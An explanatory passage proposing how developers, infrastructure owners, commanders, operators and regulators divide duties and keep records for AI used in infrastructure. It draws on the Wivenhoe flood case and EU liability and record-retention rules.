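Courts usually settle liability years after an event, so an organisation needs to decide beforehand who does what and who keeps which records. The division below is a proposal based on these cases, and no country requires all of it.

| Who | Main duties | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the AI, disclose what it can't detect and correct known faults | Software versions, test results, design assumptions and warnings given to the owner |
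| Infrastructure owner | Decide whether to use the AI, and provide trained staff, independent checks and a fallback | Reasons for using the AI, who approved each ethical weight, results of drills, and the AI's logs |
| Commander | Set and revise goals and limits, and explain the trade-offs | Each limit and change, with the time, the known facts, the reason and the rejected options |
| Operator | Monitor the AI, approve or stop actions within the limits, and report anything odd | Alerts, approvals and overrides, with a brief reason |
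| Regulator | Approve the rules for sharing losses, check that oversight works and investigate failures | Approved rules, objections from the public, inspection results and published findings |

In the case of the failed phone masts, an investigator could use these records to find out whether the developer had warned the company about the missing phone data, and whether that warning reached the director. If it stopped at the purchasing department, the owner is more to blame than the director. If the director read it and left the limits unchanged, the director has to explain why.

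A commander who changes a limit should record the reason at the time, because later recollection is less reliable. At Wivenhoe, a short note of the engineers' meeting on 9 January recorded the expected inflow, the danger to the bridges and the decision to hold releases steady. The trial judge accepted the note as accurate but found some of the engineers' later testimony unreliable. In an emergency, a one-line entry or a voice recording is more realistic than a long form.

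Records also have to be kept much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. The Wivenhoe claim began in 2014, about three years after the flood, and the trial opened in December 2017. Under the EU's new product liability rules, people generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no later than ten years after the product came onto the market. That limit is 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly. An infrastructure owner should keep the records of a serious event for at least ten years, and keep the software version that was running, because the logs are hard to interpret without it.

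Detailed records can discourage honesty if staff expect every entry to be used against them. European aviation law partly protects people who report safety problems, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Infrastructure regulators could adopt a similar rule. An operator could then admit to approving a bad AI recommendation after a ten-second check with less fear of ending her career, and her report could help expose a workload that leaves too little time for proper checks.

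The regulator needs to be accountable as well. If it approves a rule for sharing losses that two competent engineers could read in opposite ways, it should have to explain that approval after a disaster, just as the commander has to explain the decision.
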